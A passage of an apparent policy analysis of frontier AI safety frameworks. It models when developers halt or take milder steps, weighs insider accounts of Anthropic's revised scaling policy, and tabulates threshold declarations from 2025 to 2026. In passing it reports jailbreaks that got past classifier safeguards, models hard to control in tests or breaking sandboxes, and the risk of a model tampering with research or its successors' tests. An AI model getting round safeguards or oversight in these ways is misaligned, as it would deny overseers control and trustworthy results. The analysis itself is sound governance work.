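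Let L = 100, c_H = 40, c_M = 6 and r = 0.6. Without the intermediate response, the developer does nothing until p reaches 0.40, then halts. With it, the developer switches to the intermediate response at p = 0.10 and does not halt until p reaches 0.85.

At p = 0.30, the developer expects to lose 30 by continuing and 40 by halting, so under a stop-or-continue rule it continues and makes no declaration. The intermediate response reduces the expected loss to 18, including the remaining risk, so the developer takes it and makes a declaration. At p = 0.60, the expected loss from continuing is 60, so the developer would have halted under the stop-or-continue rule. It now chooses the intermediate response instead, because the expected loss is only 30.

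Outsiders also learn more from the developer's silence. If every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a silent developer has an average p of 0.20 under the stop-or-continue rule and 0.05 when the intermediate response is available.

### Whether less harm remains

Earlier declarations do not guarantee less danger. If every value of p is again equally likely, the expected harm that remains under the stop-or-continue rule is 0.08L, all of it from systems with p below 0.40. Adding the intermediate response raises it to 0.1475L.

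That change combines two opposite effects. Between 0.10 and 0.40, the developer takes some precautions instead of none, which removes 0.045 of harm. Between 0.40 and 0.85, it takes partial precautions instead of halting, which adds 0.1125. The second range contains the more dangerous systems, so the loss from fewer halts outweighs the gain from earlier action.

The result reverses when the intermediate response is much better. If r = 0.9, the developer never halts, even when it is certain of danger, yet the remaining harm falls to 0.052. Harm falls despite fewer halts because the intermediate response works nearly as well as a halt.

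With these costs, the remaining harm rises as r increases from 0.15 to 0.66, because the developer gives up more halts and the safeguards do not make up the difference. A safeguard that removes two thirds of the danger therefore leaves more harm than one that removes half. The harm peaks at about 0.173 when r is 0.66, the point at which the developer stops halting altogether. It falls below the original 0.08 only when r exceeds about 0.84.

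The result also depends on how many highly dangerous systems there are. A uniform spread from 0 to 1 favors the off-ramp view because it makes a system with p near 0.8 as common as one near 0.1. If no system had p above 0.5, the intermediate response would reduce the remaining harm from 0.16 to 0.106. The two rules do equally well when the highest p is about 0.62. Intermediate responses could therefore do good while AI systems are only moderately dangerous and do harm once systems become more dangerous, even if the framework and the company's attitude stay the same.

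### Rivals and the cost of stopping

Competition changes the comparison by making a halt more expensive. Suppose that rivals would take a halted company's customers and staff, raising c_H to 120. This exceeds L, so the developer will not halt even if it is certain that the system is dangerous. Under the stop-or-continue rule, it never acts, and the remaining harm is 0.50. With the original intermediate response (r = 0.6), it acts once p reaches 0.10, and the remaining harm falls to 0.203.

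A middle option can replace a halt only if the developer might otherwise have halted. If the developer would have continued regardless of the evidence, even a mediocre safeguard is an improvement. Much of the dispute about graduated responses is therefore a factual one about whether each company would really have stopped. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to make a pause depend on its lead over competitors suggests that it thinks c_H varies with their position.

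The model is also a reason to be careful about demanding longer halts. If a stricter framework raised c_H from 40 to 60 under the stop-or-continue rule, the effective trigger would rise from 0.40 to 0.60 and the remaining harm from 0.08 to 0.18. Andreoni's argument about penalties applies almost unchanged, because the company needs stronger evidence before it will begin a halt that is more thorough on paper.

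Lowering c_H, the developer's loss from halting, avoids the trade-off. If c_H falls to 20, the developer halts at 0.20 under the stop-or-continue rule, which leaves harm of 0.02. With the intermediate response, it acts at 0.10 and halts at 0.35, which leaves harm of 0.0275, compared with 0.1475 when c_H was 40. Alaga and Schuett repeat practical advice that would help, which is to plan in advance which other projects would use the idle computing power during a pause and to avoid promising release dates. Their main proposal, that competitors pause together, would also lower c_H because a company that halted would fall less far behind.

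### Intermediate responses that expire

A deadline would change the developer's choice. Suppose the developer misses the deadline for its full safeguards with probability 0.25, and the intermediate response then becomes a halt. The developer incurs c_M in every case, and c_H as well if it misses the deadline. Assume the halt comes early enough to remove all the risk.

The expiry changes the expected cost of the intermediate response from 6 + 40p to 16 + 30p. The developer begins to act at p = 0.23 and chooses an immediate halt at 0.80. The remaining harm is 0.114, lower than with an open-ended intermediate response but higher than the 0.08 under the stop-or-continue rule. The expiry leads to fewer early declarations but more halts.

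| Choices and costs | First acts at p | Chooses a halt at p | Share of cases with any action | Share ending in a halt | Remaining harm, as a share of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt or continue only | 0.40 | 0.40 | 60% | 60% | 0.08 |
| Intermediate response, r = 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 90% | 15% | 0.1475 |
| Intermediate response, r = 0.9 | 0.07 | Never | 93% | 0% | 0.052 |
| Halt or continue only, c_H = 120 | Never | Never | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
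| Intermediate response, r = 0.6, c_H = 120 | 0.10 | Never | 90% | 0% | 0.203 |
| Intermediate response, r = 0.6, with a 25% chance of lapsing | 0.23 | 0.80 | 77% | 34% | 0.114 |

Schelling described a similar device, the threat that leaves something to chance. A government may be unwilling to start a nuclear war deliberately but willing to take a step that risks one. Likewise, a developer may accept a one-in-four chance of a halt on evidence that would not lead it to choose a halt outright.

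If the chance of lapsing is 0.75 or higher, the developer gains nothing from the intermediate response and again acts only at p = 0.40. The same arithmetic applies if someone else imposes the halt. A mild first response does little to encourage a company to admit a danger if it expects that the admission will probably lead a regulator or its own board to stop the work.

The deadline is hard to enforce because the developer has a reason to grant itself an extension when the date arrives. Averaged over all values of p, its expected cost is 32 under the stop-or-continue rule, 25.25 with an open-ended intermediate response and about 28.6 with one that may lapse. The developer would therefore prefer an intermediate response with a deadline to none at all, but would rather have one without a deadline.

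Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a way to deter organisations from backing out. Developers and other organisations would file plans with a public registry, stating which events would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They could also post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act on a declared trigger. Mengesha expects companies to resist, because ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and fixed triggers limit what managers can do under pressure.

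Such a bond would be harder to evade if it were tied to the expiry of an intermediate response rather than to a capability threshold, because outsiders can check a date far more easily than a capability. If the developer decides for itself whether a system has reached the threshold, the bond gives it a financial reason to find that the system has not.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

Responses also have costs. In the main example, the developer's average spending on responses falls from 24 to 10.5 when the intermediate option becomes available. If L included all the harm to society and the developer's response costs were the same as society's, the option would be an improvement overall despite the extra risk. This matches Siegel and Strulovici's result for courts.

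A developer may well count less of the loss from a catastrophe than society does, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose and many of the people harmed would be neither its customers nor its shareholders. Suppose the response costs stay the same but society's loss is larger than L. Adding the intermediate response then makes society worse off if society's loss is more than 200, twice what the developer counts. With r = 0.9, society gains however large its loss is. So when the developer and the public disagree about the stakes, the case for an intermediate response depends heavily on how effective it is.

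The model also assumes that the developer knows r. A developer that believes its safeguards remove 90% of the risk when they remove only 60% will act early and never halt. The remaining harm is about 0.201, compared with 0.1475 for a developer that has the same safeguards and judges them accurately. An outside test of the safeguards may therefore be as useful as an outside test of the AI system.

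Another assumption is that the developer knows p. In practice, it has to spend resources gathering evidence and can choose not to. Consider a test that is equally likely to raise or lower the developer's estimate of p by 0.10. Under the stop-or-continue rule, the test is worth 5 at p = 0.40, because the result determines whether the developer halts. With the intermediate response available, the test is worth nothing at p = 0.40, because the developer will use the same response whatever the result. The test is useful near the new triggers instead, and is worth 3 at p = 0.10 and 2 at p = 0.85.

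Siegel and Strulovici found a similar pattern in their three-verdict court. The extra verdict made evidence more valuable below the conviction threshold and around the boundary between the two guilty verdicts, but less valuable just above the conviction threshold. A wide middle range may therefore make a developer less interested in learning more. The developer can run a system under extra monitoring for a long time without finding out whether the danger would justify a halt.

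Finally, the developer in the model decides afresh each time, regardless of its earlier promises. If a halt clause bound it to stop at p = 0.40, and it could use the intermediate response only below that point, the remaining harm would fall to 0.035, less than half the figure under the stop-or-continue rule. The developer would still act early, and no halts would be lost.

The binding clause would also restore the incentive to conceal. A developer with p = 0.60 would much prefer the intermediate response and could get it by reporting p = 0.39. If nobody outside can check the estimate, the clause has no effect and the harm returns to 0.1475. In Schelling's example, an army commits itself by burning its bridges, which works because the enemy can see the smoke. A halt clause likewise needs a way for outsiders to see that its condition has been met.

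One criticism of Kahn's ladder is that it relies on rational choice, which Arms Control Wonk thought might be scarce once a nuclear war had begun. The same criticism applies to a model that compares expected costs. People may choose a middle option simply because it is in the middle, an effect that choice experiments have studied. Executives who take a mild first step may also find the next one easier, or may feel that they have already done their part.

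### Predictions that could separate the two views

Useful comparisons between the two views hold the evidence of danger roughly constant while changing which responses are available or how burdensome they are. Counting intermediate responses cannot settle the dispute, because both views predict that they will outnumber halts. Counting declarations cannot settle it either, because more capable AI systems should produce more of them under any rule.

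If the off-ramp view is right about a company, the record should contain some of the following:

- Staff or directors can identify a halt that the company seriously considered and then dropped when someone proposed a milder measure.
- After the company adds intermediate responses to its framework, it halts less often on evidence that would previously have led it to stop.
- Temporary measures outlast their purpose. The company renews them repeatedly, or ends them in time for a launch when the full safeguards are still unfinished.
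- The company uses mild responses even when its own documents express little doubt about the danger.
- The substitution is most visible at companies with a comfortable lead, because they could have afforded to stop.

The honest-declaration view leads to different expectations:

- When the required response becomes cheaper, declarations come sooner and rest on weaker evidence. Some concern systems that the company had recently described as just below the threshold.
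- Declarations are common at thresholds that require safeguards and rare at thresholds that require a halt, even where the test results are similarly ambiguous.
- When a declaration would be expensive, the company redefines the threshold, disputes the test or orders another study.
- Documents or testimony that emerge later show a wider gap between private estimates and public statements under stop-or-continue rules than under graduated ones.

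## What insiders and critics say the options do

People who have worked on frontier safety frameworks describe how the prospect of a halt affected their judgement, and outside critics have replied to them. These accounts are good evidence of pressure, because people can report feeling pushed towards a conclusion. They are weaker evidence about outcomes, because nobody at Anthropic can observe what the company would have declared under a different policy, and people who took part in a decision usually think it was reasonable. Most of the people giving these accounts also have something at stake, such as a job, shares or a long-held public position.

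### Karnofsky's role and interests

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is the fullest account from inside a developer. He led the writing of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy and published his reasons the day the company released it, stressing that the views were his own. In 2023 he worked with METR to develop the idea of such policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later. He is defending his own work, but he is also criticising an approach he helped design, which makes his description of its faults more credible.

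Karnofsky also has a financial interest. A commenter under the post complained that hardly anyone had mentioned it, and wrote that Karnofsky stood to become a billionaire through his wife when Anthropic went public. A rule that could stop Anthropic's training would put that wealth at risk.

Karnofsky openly holds two premises that many of his critics reject. He thinks a safety policy should reduce risk as much as possible relative to the harm it does to the business, because rules that burden companies heavily and achieve little provoke a backlash. He also says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He hoped they would push companies to prepare safeguards and would give regulators tested practices to copy.

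### How the duty to halt affected Anthropic's assessments

The pressure came from the policy's higher thresholds, which covered state weapons programmes and accelerated AI research. Staff understood these thresholds to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach such thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protections in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

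Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would therefore have obliged Anthropic to slow down or stop on its own. Karnofsky thought this could do the company extreme damage and bring little visible public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the abilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough, but he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

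A commenter called aysja replied that such pressure should cast serious doubt on the company's ability to govern itself. Karnofsky answered that he had meant psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, rather than pressure from executives.

His report of the pressure is convincing because it embarrasses his employer. His view that the calls were reasonable deserves less weight, because he was under that pressure himself and outsiders cannot inspect the evidence he relied on. Even if each call was defensible by itself, the ambiguous cases could all have gone the same way. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, supports his report of the pressure. In a comment quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Thomas wrote that tying precise thresholds to a halt had distorted both incentives and beliefs. Neither man identifies a model that Anthropic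 should have declared over a threshold but did not.

### Reachable and unreachable safeguards

Anthropic did put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. Its researchers prioritized classifiers, which detect and block dangerous exchanges, largely because the policy required models to resist jailbreaks. Making the classifiers work also took engineers, staff who handled complaints about wrongly blocked requests, and partner companies that serve the models on their own platforms. Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy, but he is unsure that the result justified the effort.

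He calls the effect on security mixed. Some staff thought ASL-3 meant that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access could not steal a model's weights, while others had a much lower standard in mind. The focus on weights may also have drawn attention away from routine security.

When Anthropic turned to ASL-4, the urgency disappeared. The company could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or it could improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky concluded that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, just as he would run a five-kilometre race faster chasing his personal record than the world record.

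Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, doubted that even ASL-3 had succeeded. He estimated that someone could get around the safeguards on basically any model with about ten hours of work. Another commenter pointed out that Habryka's example concerned a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 protections did not cover at the time. The researchers behind the example agreed, but said that they had later bypassed the biological safeguards too, with roughly 40 hours of work, and that the flaw had since been fixed. If an intermediate response stops only casual misuse, it is a poor substitute for a halt.

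### The grey zone

Karnofsky says Anthropic had been in a "grey zone" of ambiguous test results since May 2025, and he draws a conclusion from this zone about when a halt would be useful.

The people who designed the first policies imagined a single line between safe and dangerous models. A company would reach it early enough to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. Karnofsky now thinks a company may become unable to show that its model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous. He expects that a company that stopped that early would look deluded and alarmist in the current political climate, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

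Karnofsky makes a similar prediction about the old policy's escape clause, which allowed an exception if competitors were less careful. Some people hoped that invoking it would cause useful public alarm. He expects that nobody would have reacted, and that other developers would have learned they could drop their own commitments once these became inconvenient.

This is a strong argument that a halt by one company would fail as a warning, but it doesn't show that continuing is safe, because nobody knows how dangerous the models in the grey zone are. Aysja argued that if companies cannot measure the risk, they cannot know whether they are acting safely, yet Anthropic responded by removing its red lines. Karnofsky replied that stricter commitments are not necessarily less reckless, and that the new policy puts Anthropic in a better position to reduce risk worldwide.

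Intermediate responses are most useful in the grey zone, but if that zone lasts for years, a company could keep relying on them and never reach a point where stopping seemed necessary. Chris Painter of METR raised this concern in February 2026, in remarks that thezvi quotes. He feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger increases slowly with no single moment that sets off alarms. He nonetheless liked the new policy's emphasis on open risk reporting.

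### Removing the duty to halt and adding milder responses

Anthropic could have reduced the pressure by adding responses milder than a halt, but it removed the duty to halt instead. Karnofsky says the biggest change in version 3.0 is the retreat from implied promises to pause unilaterally.

Karnofsky expects the change to make Anthropic's Risk Reports more honest. A safety case is meant to show that the company has met a particular standard, so its conclusion is set in advance. A Risk Report describes the level of risk, whatever it is. Karnofsky wrote that honesty is easier when a company has not attached "excessive/unreasonable self-imposed consequences" to certain conclusions. This was a prediction, since Anthropic published its first Risk Reports along with the new policy.

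Anthropic could instead have added milder responses, letting a model above the higher thresholds operate under restrictions the company knew how to build, such as use by a small internal group or slower scaling, and keeping the halt in case those restrictions failed. Version 2.2 offered very little between continuing and stopping for a model that needed protection against state attackers, because Anthropic had not yet defined the safeguards for higher thresholds.

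Karnofsky's evidence supports the general claim that people find it harder to make a declaration when it would hurt their company more. Either reform would have reduced that harm. His account of ASL-3 is better evidence for adding milder responses, because Anthropic activated those safeguards without proof of danger while the halt clause was still in force. His account of ASL-4 is a good argument against a halt that can end only when the company meets an unreachable standard. But Anthropic never tried achievable restrictions backed by a halt at those higher levels, so his experience cannot show whether that would have worked.

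He considered keeping the old commitments alongside the new documents but rejected the idea. He thought safety teams could not plan around both an achievable roadmap and a much more demanding list of requirements. Risk Reports could have coexisted with the old policy, but whoever wrote them would constantly have had to argue either that the models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards met the requirements.

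The numerical model of a developer's choice supports this second objection when the developer is unlikely to meet the standard, because a temporary measure that will probably turn into a halt does little to encourage early declarations. Karnofsky evidently thought that Anthropic would probably miss the ASL-4 standard. If the company would probably meet a standard, a halt tied to it would preserve much more of the incentive to declare early.

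### Whether the halt clause had any force

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, accepted much of Anthropic's reasoning but thought the old clause had been useful. Under it, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have broken a well-known promise and drawn public scrutiny, perhaps even action from regulators. They do not expect the same reaction if Anthropic finds the risk unacceptable in a Risk Report and defends the release anyway. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, but that is compatible with finding the clause useful, because a promise can make going ahead more embarrassing without making a pause likely.

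GovAI compared three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind its competitors. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. Williams and Freund preferred the third option. They also suggested inexpensive commitments that Anthropic could have made alone, including minimum spending on its safety goals and board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

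The escape clause therefore tempts a company to misreport its own contribution to the danger instead of how dangerous its model is. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic can still decide to proceed based partly on a comparison with competitors, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the Risk Report.

Several insiders agree that the clause would not have produced a halt. Karnofsky does not believe any frontier company will slow down significantly because of this kind of policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that stopping would not have helped anyone. A commenter who appeared to have inside knowledge of the company wrote that a developer that does pause will do so because it would have wanted to anyway. If they are right, intermediate responses could not have displaced halts at these companies, because no halts would have happened. But Kaplan helps run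 Anthropic, so his statement that the company would not stop is partly a statement of its intentions, not independent evidence that halts are unrealistic.

Habryka reports that Anthropic employees previously told him, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy bound the company, and that some said it was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once dismissed a critic, writing that the conditions for a pause were very clear. He now says he was describing the text, which Anthropic was free to change. According to thezvi, Thomas conceded that the early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be, and he included himself among those who had acted poorly. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in the complaint, but that he had seen few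 specific examples of who had promised what. Insiders' statements about a future halt have changed along with company policy, so they are a poor basis for forecasts.

Another commenter argued that the clause failed because nobody believed it, and that if competitors had been certain Anthropic would stop, they might have behaved differently and made a race less likely. Karnofsky anticipates this objection in his post. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by a leader as an opportunity.

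Mowshowitz, a longstanding critic of AI developers, credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its promise. But he argues that the promise worked because breaking it would make people angry, and that Anthropic has now given up this form of enforcement. He expects the company to invest too little in precautions now that it no longer faces the prospect of having to stop. In Karnofsky's experience, by contrast, most of the old policy's force came from everyone in the company knowing that its leaders had publicly declared a goal. He says a team that missed a goal would still face embarrassment and poor performance reviews, but he calls it an open question whether the new goals will be as powerful.

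thezvi also names an outcome that would change his mind. If Anthropic pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself, he has promised to say publicly that he was wrong. Neither he nor Habryka thinks that the company should have paused merely to honour the old text.

### Pressure that does not come from a halt clause

Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' frameworks in 2025 in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The paper is part of a series that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from superintelligent AI, hosts for its staff's personal opinions. Like Karnofsky, the three believe that developers are under pressure to avoid honest assessments, but they trace that pressure to a different source. They argue that an honest estimate of the total risk would discourage investors and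 lead policymakers to ask whether the companies should exist at all.

If every framework replaced its halt clause with a milder response, companies would have one less reason to understate danger, but they would still have to reassure investors and governments. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so it has more investors to reassure. Karnofsky's account can't establish how much of the pressure to understate danger came from the policy and how much from the business, because he worked under both.

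Collman and colleagues also doubted that the existing halt clauses would stop much. They called the commitment in OpenAI's 2023 framework effectively toothless. It barred further development of models at the highest risk level but made an exception for "safety-enhancing" work, and it allowed development that increased a model's abilities if the company could reasonably assure itself that this was safe. Such exceptions give a company a way to avoid halting even without a formal set of milder responses.

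They also noticed a smaller change at Anthropic. Its first policy promised to manage the company's plans and finances so that it could support a pause in training, but a later version dropped this promise. Keeping it would have made a halt cheaper, and so easier to justify on weaker evidence.

### What employees said in November 2026

Recent testimony from inside the companies is mostly anonymous. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had become difficult or impossible to control in tests. She drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies.

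The companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought the control problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

Instead of halting, a company could withhold a model from the public and use it internally. It would appear cautious, yet it could keep training more powerful models and using them in its own research. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged the weakness of that approach, telling Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that the options included limited access through products for businesses, science and mathematics, which would let a company keep earning money from a model it considered too dangerous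 to release in full.

However, Mills does not report that either company had decided to halt and then chose internal use instead. Her sources are unnamed, so readers cannot tell how many work on safety or own shares. Her interviews cover Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google DeepMind. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, noted that neither company had announced a general suspension of releases. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol a week earlier, though these were not the models under debate.

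Two days before the Axios report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers had reliable ways to control them. Mills describes the proposal as industry-wide, and Exame points out that it did not commit any company to stop. So Pachocki, like Karnofsky, preferred restraint that would apply to competitors too.

Both companies answered the employees' concerns by citing intermediate responses. OpenAI mentioned new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic mentioned a delay to pretraining that gave it more time for security. Executives would give that answer whether they had used these measures to avoid a halt or had never considered halting and had adopted them as extra precautions. Internal records of the options that executives rejected would help show which was the case.

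## The record of threshold declarations in 2025 and 2026

A system card is a report on testing and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have used these cards to announce most of their threshold findings. If the honest-declaration view is right, developers should declare more readily when the required response is less burdensome.

### Findings by date

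Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos has looser safeguards and is available mainly to vetted users.

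The table leaves out OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, which accompanied several pauses.

| Date | Developer and model | Threshold | Finding | Response | Ready on the day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 threshold for weapons | Could not rule it out | Classifiers and stronger security for the weights | Yes |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Early-warning alert for cyberattacks | Reached the alert but not the threshold | More frequent testing and faster work on safeguards | Safeguards still in preparation |
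| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High in biology | High, as a precaution | Biological safeguards | Yes |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 thinking | High in biology | High, as a precaution | Biological safeguards | Yes |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | High, as a precaution | Monitoring and trusted access | Yes |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High in cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement | High in the first two, below it in the third | Safeguards adapted to each model | Yes |
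| July and September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | CB-2 | Not reached | None required for CB-2 | Not applicable |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 and CB-2 | Reached CB-1 but not CB-2 | Classifiers on Fable, vetted access to Mythos | Yes |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | CB-2 and automated AI research | Reached neither, with uncertainty about the second | Same arrangement as for Mythos 5.1 | Not applicable |
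| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, its research as a whole | Automated AI research | Reached, on the basis of expected progress | Anthropic was still evaluating the implications | No |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | High in AI self-improvement | Reached, though GPT-6.2 Sol did not | More monitoring and stronger containment | Yes, by OpenAI's account |

The entry for Opus 5 and 5.5 is partly an inference. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi described CB-2 as a new threshold that Anthropic had still not triggered in November, so the company cannot have triggered it for the earlier Opus models.

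Google DeepMind sets its early-warning alerts below its thresholds to give itself time to prepare. The alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't count as a threshold declaration, because the company concluded that the model had not reached the threshold itself. It is still the sort of announcement we would expect if the honest-declaration view is right, since more testing is only a small burden on a company.

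The table contains no finding from Meta or xAI. Their models may have stayed below the thresholds, but the companies may also have tested less thoroughly or published less.

### How many declarations were precautionary

Eight of the entries are threshold declarations, counting a launch that covers several models or thresholds as one. Four of the eight were clearly precautionary. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had "not yet determined" whether the model's abilities required ASL-3 protections. OpenAI treated both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 thinking as High without definitive evidence that they could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It took the same approach to cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex.

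GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" all three models as High, and it had also used "treating" for its precautionary findings. A month later, OpenAI wrote more firmly that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the High threshold. The other three declarations, all from September 2026 or later, state that a threshold was met.

These cases show that a developer will sometimes act on weak evidence. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic therefore added safeguards on much weaker evidence than it would have wanted before halting. All four precautionary declarations came before Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally. Halt clauses at higher thresholds did not prevent early declarations at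 lower ones, where the response was only extra safeguards.

### How many came when the safeguards were ready

In seven of the eight declarations, the developer already had the required safeguards in place. The exception is Anthropic's declaration of 10 November about automated AI research.

Anthropic's first declaration shows how this readiness came about. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic began working towards the standard while its newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need it, but that it expected one of its next models might. By the time Anthropic released Opus 4, it had classifiers that blocked dangerous answers in real time and slower, more powerful ones that searched past conversations for jailbreaks. It had already done most of the work the response required, so declaring that it could not rule out the threshold took little more.

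The response was also fairly easy to maintain, so a company can acknowledge that a model has CB-1 abilities and still sell it to nearly everyone. Anthropic described the operational burden of ASL-3 as reasonable. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

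The companies' own rules make the count of seven out of eight almost inevitable, so it is weaker support for the honest-declaration view than it appears. If OpenAI obeys its rule against deploying a High model without sufficient safeguards, and announces its findings at launch, the safeguards will always be ready on the day. The record would be the same whether a developer was honest and prepared early or suspected a problem for months and said nothing until its safeguards were finished.

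Three dates would distinguish between these developers: when staff first thought the model might have reached the threshold, when the safeguards were ready, and when the company made its declaration. Developers rarely publish the first date. In a passage of the GPT-6.2 system card quoted by thezvi, OpenAI wrote that it had begun preparing to cross its Critical threshold in biology and was developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards. If it later declares a model Critical, outsiders will at least know that preparations had begun by November 2026.

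GPT-6.2 Astra also shows why a model's release may be the wrong time to check for safeguards. OpenAI called it the first model at High in AI self-improvement that it was deploying externally, which leaves open whether an internal model had reached that level earlier. The company had already been using GPT-6.2 internally. The danger from self-improvement is mainly inside the company, where a model could corrupt research data or alter the code used to test its successors, so safeguards that are ready only when customers get the model may come too late. thezvi praised OpenAI for admitting the finding but doubted that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough if they were badly needed.

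Since High in self-improvement requires only security controls, the declaration was another inexpensive one.

### Higher thresholds under Anthropic's old policy

Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Before the revision, the policy's higher thresholds came with the duty that Karnofsky thought would force the company to slow down or stop.

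Anthropic never declared that a model had reached one of those thresholds. When it activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 in May 2025, it ruled out the need for ASL-4. It made similar findings for later models but acknowledged by the end of the year that these findings were becoming harder to support.

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, had not reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for AI research, which is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The model scored so well on most of the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use the results to rule out this ability, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

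Employees who use a model every day may know more about its weaknesses than any test reveals, but these employees worked for the company that a different answer would have burdened. Although the threshold in the survey carried a lighter duty than the next one up, which required ASL-4 security, a positive finding would have brought the company closer to the ASL-4 requirement.

Three weeks later, Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy. It wrote that it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. It chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels." The timing fits the concern, in the honest-declaration view, that a company may change a threshold or its consequences as a declaration becomes likely. It also fits Anthropic's explanation that nobody could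 meet the requirements alone, for which the company cited a RAND report's statement that security against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible."

### Biology after the change

A lighter duty has not led Anthropic to declare that a model has reached the higher biology threshold, CB-2. The company reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 that the model fell short of CB-2, a judgement it held "with some uncertainty." It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later.

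The evidence on Mythos 5.2 was mixed. In one exercise, expert teams had 16 hours to use the model on a difficult scientific task. In a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no submission had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

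thezvi agreed with the finding but wanted to know what result would have changed it. Without an answer in advance, each new model can be slightly better than the last and still fall short of CB-2. The old policy had the same weakness, so the revision did not cure the ambiguity by removing the threat of a halt.

Anthropic did become more definite about the lower biological threshold. It could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold, but it judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, which has a similar description. Both levels required much the same safeguards, so a change in the burden of declaring cannot explain much of the difference. Much of it is probably due to sixteen months of improvement in the models.

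Anthropic also became more willing to report a worsening risk outside the threshold system. Its August Risk Report raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had increased the company's uncertainty. This supports Karnofsky's prediction that Risk Reports would be more honest, though raising the estimate from very low to low did the company little harm.

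### Automated AI research after the change

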